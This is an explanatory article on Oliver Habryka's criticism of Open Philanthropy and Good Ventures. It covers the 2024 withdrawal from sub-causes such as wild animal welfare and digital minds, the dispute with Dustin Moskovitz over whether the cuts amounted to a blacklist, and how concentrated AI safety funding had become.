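# Oliver Habryka's critique of Open Philanthropy's influence on effective altruist and rationalist institutions

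## Who funds whom, and what did Good Ventures stop funding in 2024?

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its staff maintain LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and operate a conference venue called Lighthaven. Since 2024 Habryka has argued, in forum comments and interviews, that one foundation and its adviser decide who can work on AI safety and in the communities around it, and that they did serious harm when they withdrew from several areas that year. The foundation is Good Ventures, through which Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna give away their fortune. The adviser is Open Philanthropy, which investigates possible grants and recommends them, mostly to Good Ventures. (It has called itself Coefficient Giving since November 2025.)

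Habryka has also worked in grantmaking himself. He helped to build the software behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme that mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. He has also helped to choose grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, which collects donations and makes mostly small grants for reducing catastrophic risks, chiefly from AI. In 2023 his organisation, Lightcone, ran its own programme, Lightspeed Grants. He explained in the comments under *An update from Good Ventures* that it was meant to let donors other than Tallinn give through the same system. Open Philanthropy has both funded Lightcone and turned it down, so Habryka has inside knowledge and a grievance, and it isn't always easy to separate the two in his criticism.

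Two communities with many members in common depend on this money. Members of the effective altruism movement try to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, then fund or work on them. The movement's usual causes are global health, animal welfare and the prevention of catastrophes such as engineered pandemics or a loss of control over AI. The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong and is concerned with better reasoning and with risks from AI.

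### How a grant was made

Good Ventures has the money but no full-time employees, so it relies on recommendations from Open Philanthropy and from GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Open Philanthropy had about 110 staff by early 2024. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, Tuna and Moskovitz fund most of its grantmaking and cover its running costs.

Open Philanthropy's *What “Open” means to us* (2021) divides the life of a grant into investigation, conditional approval, formal approval, and evaluation and close. A staff member investigates a proposal and argues for it internally. If the organisation conditionally approves the grant, its grants team collects the paperwork and sends a formal recommendation to the funder, often the Good Ventures Foundation. The foundation then runs legal checks and decides whether to pay. Open Philanthropy told applicants that this stage usually took about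 a month, and that it could not legally guarantee a grant until it ended.

Refusals at that point were very rare. Of the roughly 200 grants that Open Philanthropy conditionally approved in 2016, more than 98% went through, and the remaining grantees had themselves asked to cancel or postpone. Habryka described later years similarly. In late 2024, he replied to Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who posts as lukeprog, in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures had "approximately" never rejected a recommendation. Muehlhauser answered only some of Habryka's points and did not contest this one.

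But a low refusal rate can mislead, because the donor may have rejected grants earlier in the process, or its advisers may know which grants not to propose. There are signs of both. When Open Philanthropy was still a project inside GiveWell, it assessed grants jointly with Good Ventures, which made the final decision. Later, Open Philanthropy gave its programme officers (the people who run a subject area) proportions to work within. At least 90% of an officer's grantmaking had to be of a kind that Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, then the head of the organisation, could easily imagine supporting if they knew more. Within that, up to 40% of the portfolio could be grants that the two might not actually find persuasive. The last 10% was discretionary, with a much shorter approval process.

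Staff had more freedom than most foundations would allow, but the standard in the rules was still the judgment of two particular people, one of whom was a donor.

### From two large funders to one

For a short time the communities had a second very rich patron, Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He funded work on pandemics and AI risk through his FTX Future Fund, and supported some of the same organisations as Open Philanthropy. The fund ended when FTX collapsed in November 2022, amid what *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* soon called "outrageous, unacceptable fraud". Some grantees had already planned around money that never arrived or that they had to return.

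Alexander Berger (2024) wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. Losing the fund led Open Philanthropy to cut its estimate of all future money for global catastrophic risks by more than half. It assumes by default that returns to funding are logarithmic, so halving the expected money doubles the value of the next dollar. It therefore planned to roughly double its own spending on catastrophic risks over a few years, if it could find good enough grants. This was a reasonable response, but it would also have made the field more dependent on its one remaining big donor.

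Moskovitz, as a donor, also saw the small number of funders as a problem. In a comment on *An update from Good Ventures*, he wrote that he had never thought FTX and Good Ventures together were enough, but that FTX had felt like "momentum" towards a wider set of funders. He said he became fixated on the question again once FTX was gone.

In late 2024, Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and that it gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Muehlhauser replied that this was untrue, particularly of his own AI policy team. A few months later, Open Philanthropy said that other funders had supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024, which still left about 85% coming from the couple behind Good Ventures. Habryka had counted differently, leaving out gifts that donors would have made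 anyway and giving Open Philanthropy only half the credit for a pooled fund with several donors. These percentages are shares of the money Open Philanthropy steers, not of all the money in a field.

Karnofsky stepped down as Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive in 2023 to work on AI risk full time, and Berger became sole chief executive that July. On 29 April 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *Blog Posts*, Berger announced that Karnofsky was leaving the organization for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Karnofsky and Tuna had been the two people in the old yardstick.

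Tuna and her husband were also taking a closer interest. In his March 2024 review, Berger wrote that he was working with them more than before, that Tuna in particular had recently had more appetite to engage, and that some decisions staff would until recently have made alone would now reflect the couple's input. He noted that Open Philanthropy "recommends grants" and does not control the couple's money. He called their deference to staff appropriate and expected it to continue. He also said he wanted a little more independence from effective altruism, a community and brand that his organisation could not control and did not want to. In a May 2025 podcast episode, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, the hosts summarise Habryka as placing the change at about the same time, around mid-2023 or early 2024.

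### The announcement of June 2024

Three months after that review, on 14 June 2024, Berger posted a notice from Good Ventures on the Effective Altruism Forum. Good Ventures said it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes", which together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It was not closing any whole programme, and it still expected to give more in its existing areas over time. By default, it would not enter new causes in the near term. It had already told the grantees who would lose funding immediately.

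Good Ventures said it made the decision because of the demands on its leaders' attention. It had added many areas in a couple of years without planning for the time and energy each would take from them. It wanted fewer strategies, ones on which its leaders felt "more bought in". It apologised to the grantees, said the decision did not reflect the value of their work, and acknowledged that it was very likely leaving significant opportunities unfunded. It also took sole responsibility for the decision, which it said Open Philanthropy's staff had not made.

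In the comments, Moskovitz gave insect welfare as an example. He wrote that it did not cost much, but that he had thought about it for a long time without becoming convinced that it should come ahead of chickens, cows or pigs, and that small areas like it kept accumulating. This burden has little to do with the size of the grant. The thread's main dispute became whether it explained the choice of areas or whether Good Ventures was distancing itself from a community.

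Berger (2024), in *An update from Good Ventures*, added his own apology for the "negative surprise" and for Open Philanthropy's part in failing to anticipate it. He called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially for work on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy would also set a higher bar for any recommendation that might use up Good Ventures' limited attention, so staff would have less freedom even in areas still open to funding.

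### Which areas lost their funding

Neither organisation published a list. *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift*, a forum question from the autumn of 2024, pointed this out and asked grantees to come forward. Outsiders have learned about the areas mostly from the replies there, the June thread and the fundraising posts of charities that lost money.

The cuts to animal welfare funding are the best documented. One commenter in the June thread listed wild animal welfare, all invertebrate welfare including farmed shrimp, digital minds and gene editing, and thought the list was close to complete for animals. Statements from charities support most of it. Wild Animal Initiative, which funds and conducts research on wild animals' lives, announced that it was losing its largest donor. The Shrimp Welfare Project confirmed that its Open Philanthropy grant would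 end, and the Arthropoda Foundation said it had formed partly to help insect welfare scientists who had lost Open Philanthropy's support. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reported losses in its work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals, although Wild Animal Initiative says Rethink Priorities had not been receiving Open Philanthropy money for its wild animal programme. The overall budget for farm animal welfare did not fall. According to a reply in the June thread, money from the abandoned areas would move to other work within the same programme.

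Berger himself described digital minds research, which studies whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally, as a new area that his staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures did not plan to fund. Rethink Priorities believed it had lost significant money for such research as a result, but labelled this as speculation.

There is less evidence about the other areas. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for "some kinds" of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, though he said that the boundaries were fuzzy and much narrower than Habryka had claimed. In October 2025 Berger wrote that Good Ventures was now open to digital minds, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas such as macrostrategy (research on humanity's long-run prospects), which indirectly confirmed that it had restricted all of them.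 The head of Leaf, which works with high-school students, reported a new Open Philanthropy policy against community-building grants aimed at minors, but that may have been a separate decision. The main source on rationalist community building is Habryka, who said that Lightcone had lost its funding. A commenter connected with Manifund, a grant platform, repeated this in the autumn thread.

### How 5% of one donor can be half of a field

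Both percentages in the announcement are shares of Good Ventures' own spending. For a grantee, the relevant percentage is the share of its own income, which can be hundreds of times larger in a small field.

Wild Animal Initiative received about $2 million a year from Open Philanthropy, roughly half its budget. In 2023 it raised $1.3 million from all other sources. The $2 million is a third of one per cent of the $600 million a year in Habryka's estimate. Good Ventures could drop a dozen charities with grants of that size and stay under its 5%, which is up to $30 million a year on the same estimate. The Shrimp Welfare Project was even more exposed, since Open Philanthropy provided 80–90% of its funding.

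The 10% ceiling on cuts to any one focus area doesn't protect small fields either. Most of the animal welfare programme's money goes to chickens, pigs and other farmed animals. Good Ventures could stop funding work on wild animals, shrimp and insects and still keep more than 90% of the programme.

The percentages also cover only existing funding, so the 5% excludes fields that Good Ventures had never entered, such as digital minds, and growth that grantees had reason to expect. For example, Wild Animal Initiative had thought Open Philanthropy would probably expand its support for a wild animal programme at New York University and begin to fund new projects, perhaps including a field trial of fertility control in city rats.

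Grantees did not lose their Good Ventures money immediately, because Open Philanthropy honoured the grants it had already promised, including $6 million to Wild Animal Initiative running until June 2026. Another donor also came forward fairly quickly. *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*, the charity's follow-up post, reported that the Navigation Fund, a foundation launched the year before, had committed to support all the farm animal programme's recurring grantees who were losing money, through 2026. This is roughly what Good Ventures had hoped for, and it is evidence against the idea that nobody could fill such gaps.

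But the promise was non-binding, and for Wild Animal Initiative it came to about $1 million, enough to cover three months of spending at the current rate. The charity still thought it would probably cut its budget by about 40%, mostly by giving 50–80% less to academic researchers. It knew of no other funder that was interested in wild animals and could give on Open Philanthropy's scale, which it put at $3 million a year or more. Wild Animal Initiative (2025) was still telling donors in November that its future funding was uncertain.

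## Did Good Ventures drop subjects, or exclude a community?

Good Ventures described its decision as leaving some sub-causes, but Habryka argues that it made organisations tied to certain ideas or communities ineligible altogether, even for work in areas it still funded. Most readers would take the foundation's description to mean that if it stopped funding insect welfare, a charity that works on both insects and chickens could still apply for its chicken work.

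He made this charge in June 2024, in a reply to Moskovitz on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that Good Ventures was "blacklisting various specific methods, associations or conclusions" that people might arrive at while pursuing the same aims, not simply reducing its number of priorities. His example was his own organisation, Lightcone, which he said obviously worked on AI safety, but apparently not in a way that allowed Open Philanthropy to fund it.

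He went further in a LessWrong comment later that year, writing that an organisation associated with the wrong ideas, identities or causes could get nothing, however cost-effective its other work was. Almost nobody he had talked to, he added, had understood this from the announcement. He began the comment by noting that he was speculating about "adversarial and somewhat deceptive PR optimization". He was quite confident of the broad trends, but thought he was more likely to be wrong here than on subjects where the evidence is easier to read. A participant reposted much of the comment in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift* on 6 November 2024.

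### What the claim rests on

In June Habryka cited an email he had received and things he had heard "through the grapevine". He did not quote the email, so readers can't tell whether it set out a general rule or only explained a decision about Lightcone.

The earlier history also comes from Habryka. He wrote that about fourteen months before, after six months of delays, Open Philanthropy had told him it would not fund any of Lightcone's projects except LessWrong. That was a decision about individual projects. If Lightcone could no longer get money even for LessWrong in 2024, Open Philanthropy had changed how it treated Lightcone.

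Someone on LessWrong then asked Habryka which organisations had lost all their funding because of one part of their work. He said he did not have a long list, but named Lightcone, the summer programmes SPARC and ESPR, and all the Czech groups that do AI safety and rationality community building. He said he had also heard of other organisations getting strong hints that they might lose all their funding if they started work in an excluded area.

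Habryka added that several Open Philanthropy staff members had confirmed to him that the policy was "more like a blacklist". He said they told him that Open Philanthropy could not really fund an organisation that worked in the excluded areas, though it might occasionally make an exception if such work was a very small part of what the organisation did. He did not name the staff members, but guessed that they would confirm this to the questioner too, so only people with contacts at Open Philanthropy could check the claim.

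This reported policy is narrower than Habryka's version. It concerns what an organisation does, which the organisation can change. Habryka also wrote about identities and associations, which are much harder to change.

The named cases are weaker evidence than they first appear. SPARC and ESPR both teach teenagers, so the reported policy against community-building grants aimed at minors could explain both cases without any blacklist. If rationality community building was one of the abandoned sub-causes, a rule about subjects would also have cut off the Czech groups. The same objection applies less clearly to Lightcone, because a funder could classify LessWrong by its aim, which Habryka says is to reduce the risk from AI, or as a community forum.

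Muehlhauser wrote more generally, in *lukeprog's quick takes* on 14 November 2024, that Open Philanthropy turns down the vast majority of opportunities for many reasons, and that people can't tell from a refusal which reason applied.

The best test would be an organisation with clearly separate programmes, only some of them in excluded areas. Rethink Priorities comes closest. It reported losses in particular lines of research, such as farmed invertebrates, which is what a rule about subjects would produce. Habryka suggested the research group AI Impacts as a possible future case. Open Philanthropy had funded it fairly recently, but he would not have been surprised if the funding ended, because the group wanted to think about AI sentience. At the time, the grant was slight evidence against his view.

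### One group under each rule

To see why the difference matters, suppose a group spends $900,000 of its $1 million budget on AI safety, which Good Ventures funds, and the other $100,000 on digital minds, which Good Ventures did not fund in 2024.

If the rule excludes only subjects, the group can still ask Open Philanthropy for up to $900,000, but it has to find the other $100,000 elsewhere or drop the digital minds project.

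Under the rule that staff reportedly described to Habryka, the group may be unable to ask for any funding, though 10% might count as a small enough part of its work for an exception. Otherwise it has to choose between a $100,000 project and access to $900,000, even if another donor offers to pay for the whole project. Good Ventures had said it hoped other donors would take over the areas it was leaving. A rule like this would make that harder, because a group that accepted their money for digital minds could lose its main funder.

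Under the broadest version of Habryka's claim, even dropping the project might not help a group, because the problem could be the people it employs or the events it hosts.

There is a case for judging whole organisations, because a general grant pays for everything an organisation does, and even a restricted grant frees up other money. Restricting a grant therefore won't much reassure a donor who feels responsible for whatever his grantees choose to do, and Moskovitz turned out to be roughly this kind of donor.

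### The exchange with Moskovitz

The forum's topic page for *Good Ventures* lists 143 comments under the announcement. Moskovitz wrote many of them but has since deleted his account, so they now appear under the name "anonymous". So do some comments by other people, as the hosts of a podcast with Habryka point out in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*. At least one other participant used an anonymous account and claimed to know what Open Philanthropy's staff had been told, so the label alone doesn't identify anyone. The remarks below are recognisably from Moskovitz because people answered or quoted him by name, or because he was writing about his own foundation's grants.

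The argument began when a commenter asked why digital minds research should get more of the donors' attention than technical AI safety, and suggested that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. Habryka guessed that the donors did not think the abandoned areas were valuable and that Open Philanthropy had no time to persuade them. He also guessed that they had strong views about anything that might hurt their public reputation, or that was "weird" in a way that might cause them more trouble.

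Moskovitz replied that he generally believed all the areas were valuable, at least in expectation. He called the guess about reputation and weirdness "basically right", but thought the harm also extended to the wider movement. For instance, work on digital minds might lead people to think that worries about AI depend on machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. He later took this answer back, saying readers had misunderstood what he was agreeing with.

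Habryka made his charge about blacklisting after some discussion of whether such work was costly. He argued that AI risk was too complicated for a funder to decide in advance which conclusions people may reach.

Moskovitz took this as an accusation of dishonesty. He wrote that Good Ventures really was reducing its "surface area", and had concentrated the cuts where its conviction was low and the "pain potential" was highest. He said that if the rationality community wanted "carte blanche" over how it spent money, it should find funders who sincerely believed in its approach.

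Habryka asked where he had implied that Moskovitz had a history of lying. He wrote that he did not believe this of Moskovitz or Open Philanthropy, though he disagreed with them about other aspects of integrity. He wanted Open Philanthropy, or Moskovitz himself if he had the time, to judge his effect on AI risk, and was not asking for carte blanche. Blacklisting a whole community seemed extreme and rare to him, even among philanthropists outside effective altruism.

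Moskovitz answered that time was the problem. He could not know everyone in the community, and he had disagreed with particular outcomes too often to trust it by default. Good Ventures had first tried to "take a scalpel to the problem", but he could not connect his impressions when a grant was made to its later results well enough to rely on that method. He concluded that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed" to cut back the areas that were causing trouble, and he preferred to forgo potential value. "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore", he wrote, even if supporting it seemed to do good on balance.

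Habryka thanked him for the clarification. He thought the announcement could have done more to convey the "blacklist nature" of the policy, but said he would not have called it lying. He was harsher on LessWrong, where he called the announcement "quite misleading", though that is not an accusation of lying.

This exchange is better evidence for Habryka's claim than anything he supplied, because it comes from the donor. Moskovitz acknowledged that the cuts were deliberately broad, that he had given up on sorting grants one by one, and that he wanted to stop being responsible for a community. But he did not call the policy a blacklist or explain who was eligible under it, and he still described it as reducing priority areas. So there is good reason to think the cuts went beyond a list of subjects, at least for rationalist organisations. It's much less clear that association alone was enough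 to disqualify anyone.

### Was it about reputation?

Habryka has emphasised reputational concerns most, and some of what Moskovitz wrote supports him. One commenter proposed that Good Ventures endow an independent organisation and let it fund the strange projects. Moskovitz said he had once suggested this himself, but his team had politely told him it was naive to expect critics to accept the separation.

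Moskovitz gave an example from San Francisco, where he said people reviled him and Tuna for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. He said he had not even voted for Boudin. In 2019 he and Tuna had made a grant to a group for unrelated work, and the group supported Boudin in later years. They put out a statement explaining this, but it helped only a little.

Habryka advised Moskovitz that he did not have to defend everything he funded. He argued that people cope with billionaires who spend fortunes on yachts, so they could cope with one who did not explain all his grants. He also warned that giving in to reputational threats would probably make life more unpleasant in the long run. The Boudin case is a fairly good answer to the yacht argument, since people blamed Moskovitz for a grant only remotely connected to the controversy.

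But if Good Ventures wanted to avoid bad press, its choice of cuts was odd. A commenter noted that most of the previous year's hostile coverage of effective altruism was about things Good Ventures would keep funding, especially AI risk. Moskovitz answered that there would still be plenty of negative attention, and that he belonged to the "less is less" school of PR. Habryka replied that there would also be less positive attention. He thought unusual research had attracted other large donors, including Tallinn, in the first place. Moskovitz found it counterintuitive that such donors would have stayed away if Open Philanthropy hadn't supported this work.

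Moskovitz repeatedly objected to summarizing his reasons as "PR risk", which he called "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame". He wrote that energy, attention, stress and political influence were all "more finite than capital". He was anxious that year about possible retribution for the couple's national political work, which he called "a stressful side hustle". He could bear that stress because he believed in the work, but he found it harder to spend energy on areas where he lacked conviction, and he said almost every area took some. He had deferred to others for a long time, until it became too much.

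He also distrusted the results. When he explained why he would not leave the decisions to Open Philanthropy, he wrote that experience had taught him not to trust its judgment enough either. This concern need not involve reputation, since a donor whose grants got no press coverage could still conclude that his advisers were choosing badly.

He also objected on moral grounds. He wanted control over his grants and, without naming anyone, said he no longer wanted to start the day with "somebody I personally loathe getting platformed only to discover I paid for the platform".

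A disagreement about decoupling, or judging a person's claim on one subject apart from their views or reputation on others, lies behind this. Moskovitz thought that among rationalists it had become "a kind of purity test", which let in people with the most fringe opinions so long as they held at least one view that was both contrarian and true. Another participant asked who these people were, and guessed that he might be thinking of a speaker at Manifest, a forecasting conference. The participant objected that Manifest was hardly more of a rationalist event than an effective altruist one, and supposed that Open Philanthropy had provided most of its money. (Someone involved in running Manifest later wrote in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift* that it had never received any money from Open Philanthropy.) Moskovitz replied that rationalists actively made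 room for such people, even in other communities' spaces. He said he could not control which norms effective altruists chose, only whether he fuelled them.

Habryka replied that rationalists do decouple heavily, meaning that they don't dismiss someone on one topic because of a shunned opinion on another. He said this didn't mean welcoming everyone who holds a shunned opinion, and he thought the community was very selective about whom it came to respect. He had found many people on LessWrong despicable, but he saw his job in running the platform as letting other users reach their own conclusions about them.

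That dispute is about values, and better information about press coverage would not settle it. Someone who thinks a good forum will inevitably host people its founders despise can't promise a donor that the donor's money will never pay for such a person's platform. Moskovitz seemed to see this. He wrote that he had long assumed he would not live up to Habryka's values and was only trying to "get back into integrity with my own".

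Another commenter suggested that Moskovitz simply wanted to take responsibility for what he funded and to stop funding things he did not endorse. Moskovitz said this described some of his reasons but not all. The commenter's explanation is probably the best short one in the thread, partly because Moskovitz accepted it with only that reservation.

Moskovitz's complaint about "PR risk" led to a dispute over what he had originally agreed to. Habryka's guess had been reputation "or" weirdness that imposed other costs. Moskovitz said he had been pleased to see the second part go beyond reputation and had agreed on that basis, but later comments convinced him that Habryka had meant only PR. He wrote that he felt unable to make himself heard correctly and would stop, then apologised for his frustration and asked people to use his actual words instead of paraphrasing him. Habryka replied that he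 "definitely didn't just mean PR risks", or had at least used the term broadly enough to cover many of the costs Moskovitz had described.

Habryka's original sentence supports him here, since it mentioned burdens other than PR. But if "PR" also covers stress, limited time and moral responsibility, the term no longer explains much about why Good Ventures made the cuts. Moskovitz had reason to object, because most people would take "PR" to mean that he was protecting his image.

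His own choices also caused some of the confusion. He declined to explain individual decisions because more information would give critics more to attack, and he later said he meant critics within effective altruism. In his experience their attitude was "give an inch, fight a mile", so he would "choose to be less legible instead". This may have spared him some arguments, but grantees had to guess where the boundaries were.

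### Grants that had to be obviously safe

On 28 April 2025 Timothy Telleen-Lawton and his co-host published their podcast episode with Habryka. *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* summarises him as saying that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation, which put a "straight jacket" on what Open Philanthropy could fund. In this account, even a good project had to have obviously low reputational risk, because staff did not have enough communication with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

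The hosts attributed all this to Habryka and warned that the episode was "pretty one sided", which they said neither they nor Habryka were happy about. They had invited Open Philanthropy to send someone to record a separate episode. It declined but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end and linked alongside the transcript.

The summary gives reputation more weight than Habryka had in his reply to Moskovitz the year before. But the mechanism it describes would work whichever motive Moskovitz had. If a grantmaker finds a promising project that the donor might dislike, she has to ask him to find out, which uses attention he is trying to save. If she can seldom ask, she will drop some projects that he would have approved after a short conversation. He never sees those projects, so he never refuses them, which would fit Good Ventures' very low refusal rate.

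The higher bar that Berger announced in June 2024 is part of this mechanism, but he did not say that the low risk had to be obvious. That detail comes from Habryka's account. In the June thread, Berger first said that staff would face "somewhat more constraints". Habryka challenged him to survey them, predicting that they would expect a huge shift and would say they could no longer make a "non-trivial chunk" of their most valuable grants. Berger replied that he certainly agreed with "non-trivial", and that "huge" was a judgment call.

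## Does one funder decide who can work on AI safety?

Habryka's broadest argument is that Open Philanthropy influences almost everyone in AI safety, including people who never take its money. He made it between 14 June and 6 November 2024, in the same LessWrong comment where he called the announcement misleading. He was replying to someone who did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment on AI.

Habryka thinks Open Philanthropy is by far the largest source of money in the field, that it no longer supports the kind of people who started the field, and that other donors can't make up the difference. As a result, he thinks, researchers and founders learn to avoid anything that might upset the funder. He warned that he was speculating in general, and also marked many of the individual claims as guesses.

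### How large is its share?

One commenter doubted that Open Philanthropy was big enough to decide who could work on AI safety. They counted only two technical AI safety grantmakers on its website and saw grants going mostly to a few groups, such as the research organisation FAR AI and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They suggested that perhaps the field was small and Open Philanthropy was "not actually a very big funder" in it.

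Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy was definitely the biggest funder. He put its technical grants at about $50 million a year and the whole field at about $400 million, and added that it also spends heavily on policy and on recruiting and training people. The commenter still thought many people overestimated its role in technical research. Habryka agreed, and said its limited funding there had helped make the AI companies dominant in safety research.

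Open Philanthropy's $50 million is only an eighth of the $400 million total. But Habryka named the companies as the main other employers and funders, so he seems to have included what they spend on their own safety teams, which independent researchers can't apply for. If that spending came to $300 million, for example, Open Philanthropy would account for half of the rest. Habryka didn't give this breakdown or a source for either figure. The figures are also dated. A later interview with him describes his own grantmaking project as distributing $35 million a quarter.

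Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, gave a more ordinary reason for the modest spending. He said the organization had too few grantmakers, partly because it struggled to hire them, and that when it looked into what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. A funder this short of specialists will overlook good work even without a blacklist, and applicants who have no other funder still depend on those few people.

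### Who could no longer get money?

Habryka wrote that he could not think of anyone he credited with creating or shaping AI safety or the rationalist community who could still get Open Philanthropy funding. He named the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, LessWrong's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and about ten others. He also listed Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Center for Applied Rationality and the Long-Term Future Fund.

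This claim was about a recent change. Habryka said that Open Philanthropy had funded almost everyone on his list in 2022, directly or indirectly. Another commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had been the Future of Humanity Institute's most important funder, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Habryka replied that he meant Open Philanthropy as it had since become. The institute had closed by then, so nobody could test whether Open Philanthropy would still fund it.

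Habryka later added notes that narrow the claim considerably. By "unable to get funding" he meant unable to get it for the work a person considers most important. Under this definition, the many grant-funded researchers who have to adjust their plans to suit a funder all count as excluded. Habryka thought these adjustments made matters worse, because talented people would be giving up their own judgment while earning far less than they could elsewhere.

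Habryka also named exceptions. Besides AI Impacts, he thought FAR AI was a good organisation that had received money fairly recently, though he believed its staff were unhappy about pressure to train newcomers instead of doing research they considered important. He thought Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, could very likely get funding but had been avoiding it. He called Carl Shulman, another early researcher, "at least one counterexample", though he wasn't confident about him. He gave even odds that a researcher known as Buck was on the blacklist. Habryka did not report an application or a refusal for most of the names, so the list is mainly his prediction of what Open Philanthropy would do.

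A researcher who had been in the field for years called the claim about its founders "just obviously false". Many early safety researchers, including this one, now worked at AI companies or in government and did not need Open Philanthropy. This answers the suggestion that one funder had driven the founders out of the field, but it doesn't help someone who wants to work independently. Habryka also thought the companies' incentives were even worse.

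In Habryka's argument, the founders matter mainly as a signal to everyone else. He said that Open Philanthropy would never ask grantees to avoid controversy, because the request could become a scandal, but that people who did not take the hint would get less and less money. Another commenter, who was more comfortable than Habryka with playing politics, described an "intellectual monoculture" with pressure to check in before speaking. They said that Open Philanthropy had tried to block or restrain several efforts to explain AI risk plainly to policymakers. They also credited it with building much of the field, and thought that some of its gatekeeping might have prevented harm.

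Muehlhauser gave a very different account in *lukeprog's quick takes*, where he wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental premises, including whether AI could cause a global catastrophe at all. He also listed examples of staff and grantees criticising AI companies. After Habryka queried the list, Muehlhauser removed two journalists who had never been grantees. The remaining examples are good evidence that grantees can criticise AI companies, but Habryka was more worried about criticism of Moskovitz, which the examples did not cover.

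### Why refusing the money might not help

Habryka extends his argument to ARC and METR, which had mostly avoided Open Philanthropy funding. He wrote that they did this to limit conflicts of interest, which in ARC's case involved Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy. Both organisations then had to raise money elsewhere, and he believed that they had taken "a really huge fraction" of the funding available outside Open Philanthropy.

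Suppose other donors have $20 million a year for independent safety work, and ARC and METR stay independent of Open Philanthropy by raising $10 million of it. A group that Open Philanthropy has turned down then has to compete for the remaining $10 million, which makes it harder for that group to survive.

The arithmetic works, but Habryka gave no figures for it. The argument also assumes that the same donors would otherwise have supported the groups Open Philanthropy rejected, but some may have given only because they admired ARC or METR. The separation was also incomplete, since Open Philanthropy had funded ARC in 2022 and Muehlhauser said it would do so again if ARC had a use for the money.

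### Could conservative policy groups get funding?

Habryka's claim about politics drew the sharpest denial. He wrote that, as far as he could piece together, Open Philanthropy did not want to fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center", and he blamed this on Moskovitz's involvement with the Democratic Party. He argued that an AI policy group that wanted to work with Republicans might lose all its funding, so it would avoid them, and AI policy would become more partisan.

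On 7 November 2024, Zachary Robinson, who ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied only "This is false" in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift*. Habryka complained that this was an argument from authority. He suggested Robinson could have written that Open Philanthropy had become much more hesitant about right-leaning groups, but would still fund some that looked good enough. This was milder than Habryka's own claim, and he was sure that Robinson believed something like it.

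One participant offered a counterexample, the Norwegian think tank Civita, which works with conservative lawmakers, but Habryka had meant American politics. He then gave a list of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants to o1-preview, an OpenAI model, which found none to a right-of-center policy organisation in the United States. Jeff Kaufman, another participant, asked what the model would find on the left, and it identified 11 of 151 grants, including two to groups that campaign for more housing and two to the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Kaufman doubted several of these labels, since the housing movement has supporters on both the left and the right. None of the 11 grants was for AI policy, so the results have little bearing on the dispute.

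Habryka had meanwhile clarified that Open Philanthropy did fund explicitly bipartisan work, such as the Horizon fellowship, which places people in Democratic and Republican congressional offices. He also thought that many of its staff would love to fund more organisations on the right, but that Moskovitz's limits prevented them.

A week after Robinson's denial, Muehlhauser wrote that AI policy work aimed at conservatives was "especially urgent and neglected", because most people in the field were left of center. He said his team regularly recommended such work "to several funders". He disclosed Good Ventures' limits on right-of-center advocacy only after a reader noticed that he had not mentioned Good Ventures and asked whether to infer anything from this. The reader did not blame a donor for following his values, but argued that a funder this important should be open about what it won't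 support. Someone who cares about an area it won't fund might decide to earn money and donate to it instead of working in it.

Habryka's original wording was wrong, but he was right that political limits existed and that grantees had not been told clearly about them. Good Ventures relaxed the limits in October 2025.

How much those limits mattered depends on the difference between recommending a grant and paying for it. Muehlhauser's colleagues also advised more than twenty other philanthropists, and in a year had helped move tens of millions of dollars from them into work on catastrophic risks. Some of it went to organisations that Good Ventures had dropped. But these donors turned down most of the recommendations, while Good Ventures had accepted nearly all of them. Habryka guessed that most projects Good Ventures would not fund got no money elsewhere, though he would not have been very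 surprised if 60% did. For someone deciding whether to leave a job, even a 60% chance of funding is poor compared with near certainty.

Habryka therefore suggested no longer saying "Open Philanthropy is funding" a project, since people could no longer tell from the phrase whether anyone would pay. Muehlhauser agreed and said his team was already changing its language.

He disagreed that conservative projects lacked funding. He wrote that millions of dollars were available, perhaps tens of millions, but that in years of searching his team had found only a few projects that were good enough. Habryka thought that, because of its own earlier choices, Open Philanthropy didn't know most of the people who could do this work. Both could be right, because if potential founders expect a refusal, few will apply, and the grantmakers will see a shortage of good proposals.

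### Did Open Philanthropy discourage other funders?

Habryka had spent years on projects that he hoped would bring in more donors. In the June thread, he said that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund these projects and had repeatedly discouraged him from working on them. He named the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants as two of them. He held Open Philanthropy largely responsible for how concentrated funding had become.

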